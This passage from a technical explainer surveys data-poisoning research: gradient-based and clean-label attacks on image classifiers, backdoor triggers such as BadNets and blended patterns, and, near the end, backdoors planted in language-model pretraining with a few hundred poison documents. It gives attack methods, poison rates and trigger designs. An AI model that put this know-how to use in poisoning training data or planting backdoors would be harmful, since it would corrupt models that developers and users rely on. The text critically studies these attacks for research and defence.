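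$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial x_p}=\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}\big)^{\!\top}\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_p}.$$

The last factor describes how the result of training shifts when the poison shifts. One way to find it without retraining for every possible change is *implicit differentiation*. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters is zero. If $x_p$ moves a little, the parameters must move so that this gradient stays at zero, which gives

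$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_p}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_p}.$$

$H$, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. In the centroid example, the A centroid is the number $c$ that minimises $\sum_i (c-x_i)^2$ over the 110 points labelled A, so $H$ is 220 and the mixed derivative is −2. The centroid therefore moves by 2/220, or 1/110, for each unit that one poison point moves, which matches the rate implied by the formula for $b(v)$.

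For a deep network, the calculation takes a great deal of memory and computation. With ten million parameters, $H$ has $10^{14}$ entries, which would take up 400 terabytes at four bytes each. The attacker can approximate its effect without storing it, but still has to update the model after each change to the poison. The derivation also assumes that training reaches an exact minimum, but training a deep network usually stops short of one.

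Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017) reduced the computation required by using *back-gradient optimisation*, which traces the gradient backwards through the training steps instead of inverting $H$. Cinà and colleagues still consider it an open question whether an indiscriminate attack can seriously damage a deep network under practical conditions. The clean-label attacks that come closest require altering a large share of the training set, which few real attackers could do.

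### One poison sample against a support vector machine

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov worked out this gradient for SVMs in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). SVMs suit the method because only some of the training examples affect the boundary. As Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, the direction of a straight boundary is a weighted sum of training examples,

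$$\mathbf{w}=\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,\mathbf{x}_i,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C.$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ is zero for every example that lies beyond the margin on its correct side, and at most $C$ for every other example. A poison sample's contribution to the sum can therefore be no larger than $C$ times the length of $\mathbf{x}_i$. But that length has no limit, so a straight-boundary SVM has the same weakness as the centroid classifier. The researchers had to confine the poison point to a box, and in a test on artificial two-dimensional data it moved outwards until it reached a corner.

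The search starts from a copy of an ordinary training example with its label flipped. The attacker computes the gradient of the validation loss, moves the point a small step along it, updates the SVM, and repeats until the loss stops rising. The steps must be small because the gradient formula holds only while the same examples remain support vectors. If the point moves beyond the margin on the side that matches its label, its weight becomes zero and the search stalls.

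The main experiment used MNIST, a public set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The researchers trained linear SVMs to tell apart 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0, each time with 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the runs they present, a single poison sample raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each search started from an image with its label flipped, and the optimised point did far more harm than that starting point.

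The optimisation also made the poison images look more like the digits they were falsely labelled as. The lower stroke of a 7 labelled 1 straightened until it resembled a 1, and a 4 labelled 0 developed a rounded smear around its edge. These changes might make the mislabelling less obvious to a human checker.

These results show what is possible under favourable conditions. The training sets were tiny, so one sample was about 1% of the data, and the researchers chose the single-point runs as examples. When they added more points and averaged over repeated runs, the error rose steadily with the share of poison but varied widely between runs. The attacker also chooses the poison sample's label and knows the whole training set, which the researchers call generally unrealistic.

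### Poison with a correct label

A targeted attack changes only the attacker's goal in the two-level problem. The attacker tries to make the trained model assign one chosen input, the target, to a particular wrong class, rather than raise the loss on a whole validation set. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents a shortcut that avoids the two-level problem and needs no false labels.

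The shortcut uses the network's *representation* of an input, which is the vector of numbers it computes in one of its inner layers. Write $\phi(x)$ for the representation in the last layer before the output. The attacker takes the target $t$, say a photograph of a fish, and an ordinary *base* image $b$ from the class the model should wrongly assign to it, say a dog. The poison image is

$$p=\arg\min_x\;\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2.$$

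The term $\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(t)\rVert^2$ is small when the network represents the poison image and the fish in nearly the same way. The term $\lVert x-b\rVert^2$ is small when the pixels stay close to those of the dog, so that a human checker labels the image as a dog. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Shafahi and colleagues call the result a *feature collision*. Feature collisions are possible because small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a deep network's representation.

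If the owner downloads a trained network and retrains only its last layer, that layer draws a straight boundary between representations. The poison image is labelled "dog", but its representation lies among those of the fish, so training turns the boundary until that point falls on the dog side. The target's representation is at almost the same point, so it ends up on the dog side too. The target is not in the training set, so the loss does not penalise its misclassification. Because $\phi$ stays fixed, the attacker does not have to calculate how the poison would change it.

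Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a large pre-trained image network, using 900 dog images and 900 fish images as training data. They targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, adding one poison image each time. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, while clean accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang, based on estimates of each training example's influence, had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

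The researchers point out that a 100% success rate is not typical of such attacks. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison. When there are more examples than weights, training may leave a single hard-to-fit example misclassified.

The attack also became much harder when the owner retrained all the layers. In that test, on a small network and CIFAR-10 photographs, a single poisoned frog image failed to make the network classify an aeroplane as a frog. The early layers changed until the network represented the poison as a frog again, while the aeroplane's representation stayed where it was. The researchers overcame this by blending a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into about 50 different base images. The network could not easily separate the target from all of them, and training drew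 the target's representation into the wrong class. With 50 poison images, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials.

Unlike a backdoor attack, a feature collision leaves the target input unaltered, so the attacker needs no access to it after training. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition desk where guards would stop a visitor from wearing a strange accessory. However, a feature collision covers only one input, while a backdoor trigger works on any number of them, and the attacker must know in advance what the target will look like to the model.

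The attacker also needs to know $\phi$, because an image that collides with the target in one network may not do so in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tackled this with the *convex polytope* attack, which surrounds the target with poison images instead of placing each one on top of it. The attacker looks for poison images $x_j$ and non-negative weights $c_j$ that sum to 1, so that

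$$\phi(t)\approx\sum_j c_j\,\phi(x_j).$$

If the match is exact and every poison image lies on the dog side of a straight boundary, the target must lie there too, because a weighted average of positive scores is positive. This condition is easier to meet in several networks at once than an exact collision, so the attacker can compute the poison against a group of substitute networks and hope that it also works on the victim's.

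### Success rates under ordinary training

The published success rates came from very different experiments. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt these experiments in one framework, then changed one feature of each set-up at a time. They usually chose targets and classes at random and ran about 100 trials per test, so the standard error is at most about five percentage points.

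Their starting setup for feature collision used 50 poison images and a small network of the kind Shafahi and colleagues had attacked. The network's owner trained it on CIFAR-10, then retrained all its layers on the same data plus the poison. For the convex polytope attack, they started with five poison images and ResNet-18, a more modern network, and the owner retrained only the last layer.

| Change to the set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
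|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Normalised and augmented training images | 42% | 37% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Each pixel changed by at most 8 of 255 levels | 7% | 80% |
| Network first trained on different data | 16% | 100% |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Target image mirrored after the attack | 7% | 40% |

*Augmentation* means showing the network randomly cropped and mirrored copies of its training images. Developers routinely use it to improve accuracy, and here it also halved the success of both attacks. With augmentation, feature collision succeeded 42% of the time under Adam, the training procedure used in the original papers, and 51% under SGD, the most common one for image networks. For this attack, then, Schwarzschild and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that models are much harder to poison when the owner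 trains with SGD instead of Adam.

The limit on pixel changes affects whether these attacks count as clean-label. Feature collision as first proposed sets no hard limit, and in one example it made a picture of a cat unrecognisable. When the researchers kept the changes small, the attack almost always failed. Convex polytope's success rate fell by only eight points, although its original poison images were also visibly noisy.

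Fine-tuning a downloaded model on new data is no protection in itself. The test that showed a drop to 16% when the owner starts from a network trained on different data also replaced the small network with ResNet-18, and that change alone had reduced feature collision's success rate to 4%. The convex polytope attack used ResNet-18 throughout, and its success rate rose to 100%.

For a fairer comparison, Schwarzschild and colleagues then gave every attack the same task on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned and no pixel changed by more than 8 levels. In the fine-tuning test, the owner retrained only the last layer, on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the from-scratch test, the owner trained a whole network on all 50,000 training images, 500 of them poisoned. *Bullseye polytope* is a later version of the convex polytope attack.

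| Attack | Fine-tuning, network known | Fine-tuning, network unknown | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping et al., 2020) introduced *gradient matching*, which works directly on the two-level problem without solving it in full. The attacker alters the poison images so that their training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would push the target into the wrong class. Each ordinary training step on the poison then also moves the model towards the attacker's goal. The method does not depend on a fixed $\phi$, which probably explains why it did so much better when the owner trained from scratch.

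Using 250 poison images and several substitute networks raised feature collision's success rate against unknown networks to 69%. However, the poison images all came from one class, and the training set held only 250 images per class, so the attacker would have to control every image in that class. When Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at the first 100 Google image results for each CIFAR-10 class, the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of them.

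They also found that the poison rate alone doesn't determine success. Keeping it at 1%, they increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000 under each attack's original conditions. Feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while convex polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. Results from two papers that both use 1% poison may therefore not be comparable.

### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate also hides large differences between targets. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues' attack worked on 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes but on 70% of those the clean network had classified with the least confidence. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for such differences on a much larger scale in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*. They used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10 misclassified as each of the nine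 other classes, poisoning 1% of the training set and repeating every attack eight times.

The average success rate was 78.9%. The attack succeeded in every trial for 58.7% of the 900 combinations of image and wrong class, and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.4% of them. The average is three times the 26% that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured for the same attack at the same poison rate. Part of the difference is probably because Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the type of network, whereas the 26% is an average over three types, two of which the attacker had not seen.

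To predict which targets are hard, Xu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on clean data 100 times, for 40 *epochs* (passes through the training set) each, and recorded how often the models classified a test image correctly along the way. With one prediction after every epoch, each target $t$ receives 4,000 predictions, and its score is the share of them that are correct:

$$\text{EPA}(t)=\frac{\text{number of correct predictions for } t}{\text{training runs}\times\text{epochs per run}}.$$

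EPA stands for *ergodic prediction accuracy*. An image that the models get right early and keep getting right has a score close to 1.

The researchers then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. For aeroplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47.3% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.8% on the low-EPA images. A clean model's confidence at the end of training cannot replace EPA as a measure of vulnerability. In one test, two groups of aeroplanes both had an average confidence above 99%, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the group with the higher EPA and 91% on the other.

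Clean models already misclassified some of the low-scoring images. In a separate analysis, Xu and colleagues discarded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations because the clean model already predicted the attacker's chosen class. If the 93.8% includes such cases, it overstates the poison's effect. Their fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem because it used only targets that the clean models classified correctly at the end of training. In that experiment, feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of high-scoring targets and 28.4% of low-scoring ones, while bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7% respectively.

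Adding more poison helped only a little when the target was hard. On ten high-scoring (hard) images, gradient matching succeeded 64% of the time with 1% of the training set poisoned and 73% with 5%. On ten low-scoring (easy) images, it succeeded 70% of the time with only 0.1% poisoned.

EPA predicts an attack's success best for images with very high or very low scores. Across 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, but −0.51 for bullseye polytope. The pattern partly reversed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of the images with high EPA and 25% of those with low EPA. The researchers attribute this to the small number of training images per class, which makes a model's predictions erratic during training.

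Xu and colleagues want papers to report success on the hardest targets, because security is about the worst case. Hard targets are the worst case for the attacker, and success on them is the right figure when the attacker cannot choose the target, as with one particular person's photograph. A model's owner has more to fear from an attacker with many acceptable targets, such as a criminal who needs only one of a hundred malicious files to pass as harmless. That attacker can train clean models, use them to score the files and pick the easiest.

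## Backdoors planted with a trigger

A feature collision works on one input that the attacker picked in advance, while a backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger.

### Two conditions

A successful backdoor meets two conditions at once: the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, and it gives the attacker's output on inputs with it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced backdoors to deep networks and defined them by comparison with an honestly trained model. Write $f$ for the poisoned model, $g$ for the honest one, $c$ for the target class and $a^*$ for the lowest clean accuracy the owner will accept. The attacker needs

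$$\text{clean accuracy}(f)\ge a^* \quad\text{and}\quad f(\tau(x))=c\neq g(\tau(x))\;\text{ for most } x \text{ outside class } c.$$

How many inputs count as "most" is a matter of convention. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) give an attack success rate above 90% as their example in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*.

A model that classifies every image as a 7 meets only the second condition. On a balanced set of ten digits, its attack success rate is 100% but its clean accuracy is 10%, so the owner will reject it. If the model learned nothing from the poison, it meets only the first condition, and the owner will use it but the attacker will have gained nothing.

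The comparison with $g$ rules out false successes. If the trigger is a large 7 pasted over the whole picture, a model trained on clean data will also classify the picture as a 7. Smaller triggers can cause some errors in clean models too. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, adding the trigger lowered a clean model's accuracy on traffic signs from 90.0% to 82.0%.

### The mechanism in a linear classifier

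A linear classifier of digit images gives each class $k$ a score and picks the class with the highest one. With $x_j$ for the brightness of pixel $j$, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the score is

$$s_k(x)=b_k+\sum_j w_{kj}\,x_j.$$

In the MNIST digits, the pixels in the bottom right corner are always black. Their weights are therefore multiplied by zero, and any value would give the same scores on clean images. Training cannot settle them either. In logistic regression, which turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$, the gradient of the loss on an example with label $y$ is

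$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{kj}}=\big(p_k-\mathbf{1}[y=k]\big)\,x_j,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=k]$ is 1 if the label is $k$ and 0 otherwise. For a black pixel this is zero, so clean images leave the weight where it started, however many of them there are.

Now the attacker stamps a white 3-by-3 square on the corner of some images and relabels them as 7. The corner pixels of these images have $x_j=1$, and training raises their weights for class 7 and lowers them for the other classes. If $T$ is the set of trigger pixels, a stamped image gets the score

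$$s_k(\tau(x))=s_k(x)+\sum_{j\in T}w_{kj}.$$

Suppose a 3 without the square scores 8 for class 3 and 2 for class 7, so the model classifies it correctly. If each of the nine corner weights is +0.5 for class 7 and −0.5 for class 3, adding the square raises the class 7 score by 4.5 and lowers the class 3 score by 4.5. The stamped image scores 6.5 for class 7 and 3.5 for class 3, so the model classifies it as a 7.

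In practice, the clean scores change a little. Training on a stamped 3 with the label 7 also changes the weights of the pixels that form the 3, but the clean threes counteract this. Nothing counteracts the change in the corner weights. As the corner weights grow, $p_7$ on the stamped images approaches 1, and the effect of these images on all the weights fades.

Khan and Abusager tested this trigger on 8,000 MNIST images, with 0 as the target class. The table compares it with random label flips, both at a 5% poison rate.

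| Model | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, random flips | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 90.10% | 98.6% |
| Linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 83.30% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.80% | 100% |

At a poison rate of 20%, random label flips reduced the accuracy of logistic regression to 83.0%, while the backdoor left it at 89.8%. The random forest had resisted the label flips but was as vulnerable to the backdoor as the linear models, so resisting one kind of poisoning is little evidence that a model will resist the other.

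Khan and Abusager rescaled every pixel to have the same spread across the training set, which probably helped the attack on the two linear models. This rescaling magnifies pixels that are rarely lit. With 5% of the images stamped, turning a corner pixel white changes its value by about 4.6 units, instead of 1 without rescaling, so a much smaller weight has the same effect.

### Bigger triggers and simpler models

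Many trainers add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, called *regularisation*, to keep a model simple. It makes some triggers cheaper to learn than others. In a two-class model, suppose the trigger has to shift the score by $D$. Spread evenly over $n$ white pixels, this takes $n$ weights of size $D/n$, which add

$$n\left(\frac{D}{n}\right)^2=\frac{D^2}{n}$$

to the penalty. A 6-by-6 square therefore costs a quarter as much as a 3-by-3 one.

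The experiments in *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) fit this calculation. Models learned larger triggers faster, and strongly regularised models learned backdoors slowly. The paper also plots the weights of an SVM trained to tell 7 from 1. After poisoning, large weights appeared in the corner that held the trigger. Some settings gave high clean accuracy and a weak backdoor, but there were fewer of them when the trigger was larger or more visible.

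*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) shows that when a linear model has more weights than it needs to fit its data, a random pattern will work as a trigger with high probability, even if the pattern covers pixels that are not always black. This works because clean images vary in only some of the possible directions, and a random pattern lies mostly in the others, where the clean data do not constrain the weights.

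### From weights to learned shortcuts

In a linear model, the same trigger cannot change different digits in different ways, because the square adds the same amounts to the class scores of every image. For example, suppose an attack is meant to turn each stamped digit into the next one, with 9 becoming 0. The square would have to add more to the score for 1 than for 0, more for 2 than for 1, and so on up to 9, and then more for 0 than for 9, which is impossible. Cinà and colleagues had to give each class its own trigger for this reason.

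Gu and colleagues planted this backdoor in a small network, using one trigger for all ten digits. The network failed to give the attacker's intended answer on only 0.56% of the stamped images. A network can do this because its later layers can combine "the trigger is present" with "this looks like a 3".

The trigger gives the network a shortcut for fitting the poison samples. The labels on these samples contradict the shapes of the digits, and memorising each sample separately would take many adjustments to the weights. A single detector for the trigger fits them all. Gu and colleagues found such detectors in their models. In the digit network, some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. In a traffic-sign network, three groups of neurons in a later layer became active only when the trigger was present.

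Larger networks and longer training make the shortcut easier to learn. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two networks on photographs in ten classes, with a poison rate of 5% and a faint patterned trigger. ResNet-18, trained for 10 epochs, classified 42% of the triggered images as the class the attacker chose. The larger ResNet-50, trained for 50 epochs, did so for 81%. ResNet-50 also had higher clean accuracy (98.8% against 95.9%), so an owner comparing the two only on clean images would have picked the network with the stronger backdoor.

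### The BadNets experiments

The attacker in *BadNets* is a dishonest firm that trains a model for a customer, or somebody who publishes a model for others to download. Gu and colleagues first used MNIST and a standard network that classified 99.5% of clean images correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They trained one model for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network without a backdoor, and sometimes slightly lower. On triggered images, the error relative to the attacker's labels was at most 0.09%.

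The second experiment used 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs. The network had to find the signs and sort them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The researchers pasted an image about the size of a Post-it note onto stop signs and relabelled those signs as speed limits.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed limits | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
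| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues say clean accuracy fell by less than 1%. That is true for the yellow square and the flower, but with the bomb it fell by 2.9 points. The loss on speed-limit signs was larger than the average, at 12 points with the bomb and more than 3 with the other triggers. An owner who checked each class separately might have noticed this drop.

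The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is enough to show that the attack can work outside the computer, but not to estimate how often it does.

In the third experiment, a customer downloaded the US network and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs in five classes. The attacker had built this network to give random wrong answers when it saw the trigger. After retraining, it scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a network retrained from an original without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Part of the backdoor survived retraining, but it only caused extra errors and no longer let the attacker choose the output.

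The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract required another step. The researchers multiplied the weights feeding the trigger neurons by 20 before releasing the US network. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network's, and clean accuracy fell to 68.3%. Changing the weights directly is model poisoning, which an attacker who can only contribute training data cannot do.

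### When the attacker controls only the data

Gu and colleagues also adjusted the training settings in some of the digit attacks, because the network would not otherwise fit the poisoned data. An attacker who only contributes data can't change those settings. They also may not know what kind of network the owner will train or how the owner will crop and mirror the images, and the poisoned examples have to get past whoever collects and checks the data.

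These limits do not prevent the basic attack. Khan and Abusager changed only the training images and labels. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which collects 20 attacks and 32 defences in one framework, lists BadNets among the attacks that do not require control of training. Seven of the other attacks do require it, including WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern.

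Chen and colleagues assumed a weak attacker who sees neither the owner's model nor the clean training data. In face-recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images, around 50 poison samples with a hard-to-notice pattern gave an attack success rate above 90%. When the attacker only needed the system to misidentify images resembling one input, five samples were enough.

Fifty samples in 600,000 is a poison rate of about 0.008%. So few may suffice because the clean samples don't contain the trigger and so don't counteract it, just as more legitimate e-mail doesn't protect a spam filter against a word that such e-mail never contains. The poison may also be more concentrated than the rate suggests, because a face data set divides its images among many people, and 50 could be a substantial share of those labelled as the target person.

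### Visible, blended and clean-label triggers

A visible patch such as the white square is easy for a model to learn and for a person to see. The usual version is also *dirty-label*, meaning that the picture contradicts its label, which makes the poisoned images easier to detect. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed this by hiding 100 stamped and relabelled images among 50,000 and scoring the whole set with a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

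A *blended* trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image. With strength $\alpha$ and pattern $t$, the poison image is

$$x'=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,t.$$

In the linear model, each pixel now contributes only $\alpha$ times as much, but many more pixels contribute. The penalty for a shift of $D$ becomes roughly $D^2/(n\alpha^2)$ for a pattern of $n$ white pixels. If the pattern fills a 28-by-28 image at $\alpha=0.1$, $n\alpha^2$ is 7.8, close to the 9 of a full-strength 3-by-3 square. By this measure alone, the faint pattern is not much harder to learn. But it also covers pixels that real digits use, so some of the weight changes it requires would increase the loss on clean images.

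The attacker can compensate for a faint trigger in the training data by showing a stronger one at test time. Turner and colleagues, following Chen and colleagues, trained with a pattern of reduced brightness and also tested with the full-brightness version. In a linear model, a pattern ten times as strong shifts the scores ten times as far.

A more basic difficulty with clean-label backdoors is that the model learns little about the trigger if it already recognises the stamped images. Turner and colleagues tried the obvious approach of stamping photographs that already belonged to the target class and leaving their labels alone. Of the ten classes, only one exceeded 50% success, even with 25% of the images poisoned (presumably 25% of the target class, since a whole class is only a tenth of the data). If the model already recognises a stamped bird as a bird, $p_{\text{bird}}$ is close to 1,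 so the factor $p_{\text{bird}}-1$ in the gradient formula is close to zero and the trigger weights hardly change.

The attacker therefore has to make the poison images harder to recognise without making their labels look wrong. Turner and colleagues did this either by using an image generator to move each picture part of the way towards another class, or by altering its pixels, within a small limit, to raise the loss of a separately trained model. The stamp then became the easiest clue to the label, so the model learned it. Repeating the stamp in all four corners kept it visible when the owner cropped or mirrored the images.

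The stamp itself remained a visible clue. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) describes the hidden-trigger attack, which uses a form of feature collision to keep the trigger out of sight until test time. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested how well people can spot such poison. Twenty participants were told what triggers usually look like, but they did no better than chance at finding the one poisoned image in each group of five.

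### What each type costs

Papers report the amount of clean-label poison as a share of the whole training set, which can make it look small. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) lists the lowest poison rate at which each attack exceeds 90% success. The rate is 7% each for BadNets and the blended attack, but 0.40% for Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. On a data set like CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images in each of ten classes, 0.40% is 200 images. These all have to come from the target class, so they make up 4% of it.

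A clean-label attack that alters existing images also cannot poison more images than the target class contains. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) evaluates a defence with 10% of the training set poisoned for most attacks. For the clean-label attack, it uses a poisoned half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and the whole class on Tiny-ImageNet. Those are only 5% and 0.5% of the two training sets, but few real attackers could control every picture of a class.

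Feng and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to the absolute poisoning rate each attack needs. They compiled the list to promote their own attack, for which they claim a rate of 0.01% or less, or five images on CIFAR-10. They list 7% for the blended attack, more than 800 times the rate at which its inventors, Chen and colleagues, report success. They also class WaNet as clean-label, while Wu and colleagues class it as dirty-label. The minimum rate depends so heavily on the data, the network and the strength of the trigger that a single figure per attack means little.

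More poison does not always help the attacker. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 networks on a small set of clean images. As the poison rate rose, the attack success rate after fine-tuning first increased and then fell sharply. They examined this for a clean-label attack and suggest that at 10% poison the network fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes it more. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a clean-label attack at a 10% rate poisons every image of the target class, which may account for the poor fit.

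Across their tests, most defences easily removed BadNets, but the equally old blended attack resisted them well. In the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly report that many classical defences work against a patch that is the same on every image but struggle when the trigger differs from one image to the next. Someone who controls only the data may still be unable to carry out an attack that defeats these defences.

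### Who puts the trigger there?

A common objection is that backdoors are unrealistic because somebody has to place the trigger in the input after training. An attacker who can change the input could perhaps skip the poisoning and use an evasion attack on an unpoisoned model.

In many systems, the attacker supplies the input and can include the trigger. A spammer writes the e-mail, and a visitor to an office stands in front of the camera. Chen and colleagues describe a face-recognition backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary pair of reading glasses. The system identifies different people who wear them as the target person, while another pair has no effect. For a language model, the trigger can be a rare phrase that a user types or that the model reads in a document. The attack is harder to carry out when the attacker never touches the input, as with a scan that a hospital takes and analyses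 itself.

Evasion is also less convenient for the attacker than a backdoor. The attacker has to find a change that fools an unpoisoned model, and what that change looks like depends on the model. With a backdoor, as Gu and colleagues point out, the attacker chooses the pattern and can pick one that attracts no attention.

Physical triggers make the poisoning harder to hide. According to *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), earlier attacks of this kind relied on mislabelled training pictures, and an inspector can easily remove a set of mislabelled pictures of people who all wear sunglasses. The paper proposes faintly altered training images with correct labels, so that the physical trigger appears only at test time.

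Chen and colleagues also assumed that a hard-to-notice trigger stays the attacker's secret, so nobody else can use the backdoor. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) disputes this. It presents a way to construct other patterns that activate the backdoor, using access to the poisoned classifier but not to the training data or the original trigger. Someone uninvolved in the original attack could therefore use the backdoor, and a defender can look for triggers in the same way.

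## Poisoning the training of language models

A language model is a network that predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. During pretraining, each token is the label for the text that precedes it. Whoever writes a training document therefore controls both the inputs and the labels, and no annotator has to approve them.

### Where outside text enters

Developers train a language model in stages, and different people can contribute data to each. *Pretraining* comes first and uses the most text, often hundreds of billions of tokens or more, largely from the public web. Anyone who can publish a page, edit an online encyclopedia or post code can contribute to it. *Instruction fine-tuning* then trains the model on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Developers often get these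 examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could become one. Researchers have studied the feasibility of this attack less than that of planting web pages. The last kind of outside data is *preference data*, in which a person marks the better of two answers. Paid annotators produce much of it, and developers can also collect ratings from users.

Attackers can add text to pretraining data more easily than to the data for other training stages, but their text also makes up the smallest share of the data there. The main question about poisoning language models is whether that small share makes an attack less effective.

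Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, first showed that an outsider could alter web-scale data sets cheaply. They estimated that for 60 US dollars an attacker could have changed 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. This was possible because such collections often list web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the maintainers have looked at it. The researchers notified the maintainers of the affected data sets, and several added file hashes, which let a downloader check that a file has not changed.

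They also examined Wikipedia, which many developers include in their training data, and estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) cite this figure in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and add that those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining set.

Florian Tramèr, one of Carlini's co-authors, told IEEE Spectrum that attackers might not yet have a big enough incentive to poison web text, but that advertising could provide one. For example, a company might try to make the model behind a search engine favor its brand.

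### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), for example, used 0.1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. If an attacker needed a fixed share, larger models would be safer simply because developers train them on more text.

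Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of poison documents fixed while the clean data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, known as *Chinchilla-optimal*, comes from earlier research on how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random positions. The researchers also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

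Each poison document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short made-up keyword that served as the trigger, and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the keyword and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained doesn't refuse harmful requests, so a backdoor that switches refusals off would have no visible effect until after fine-tuning.

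To detect gibberish, they used *perplexity*. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

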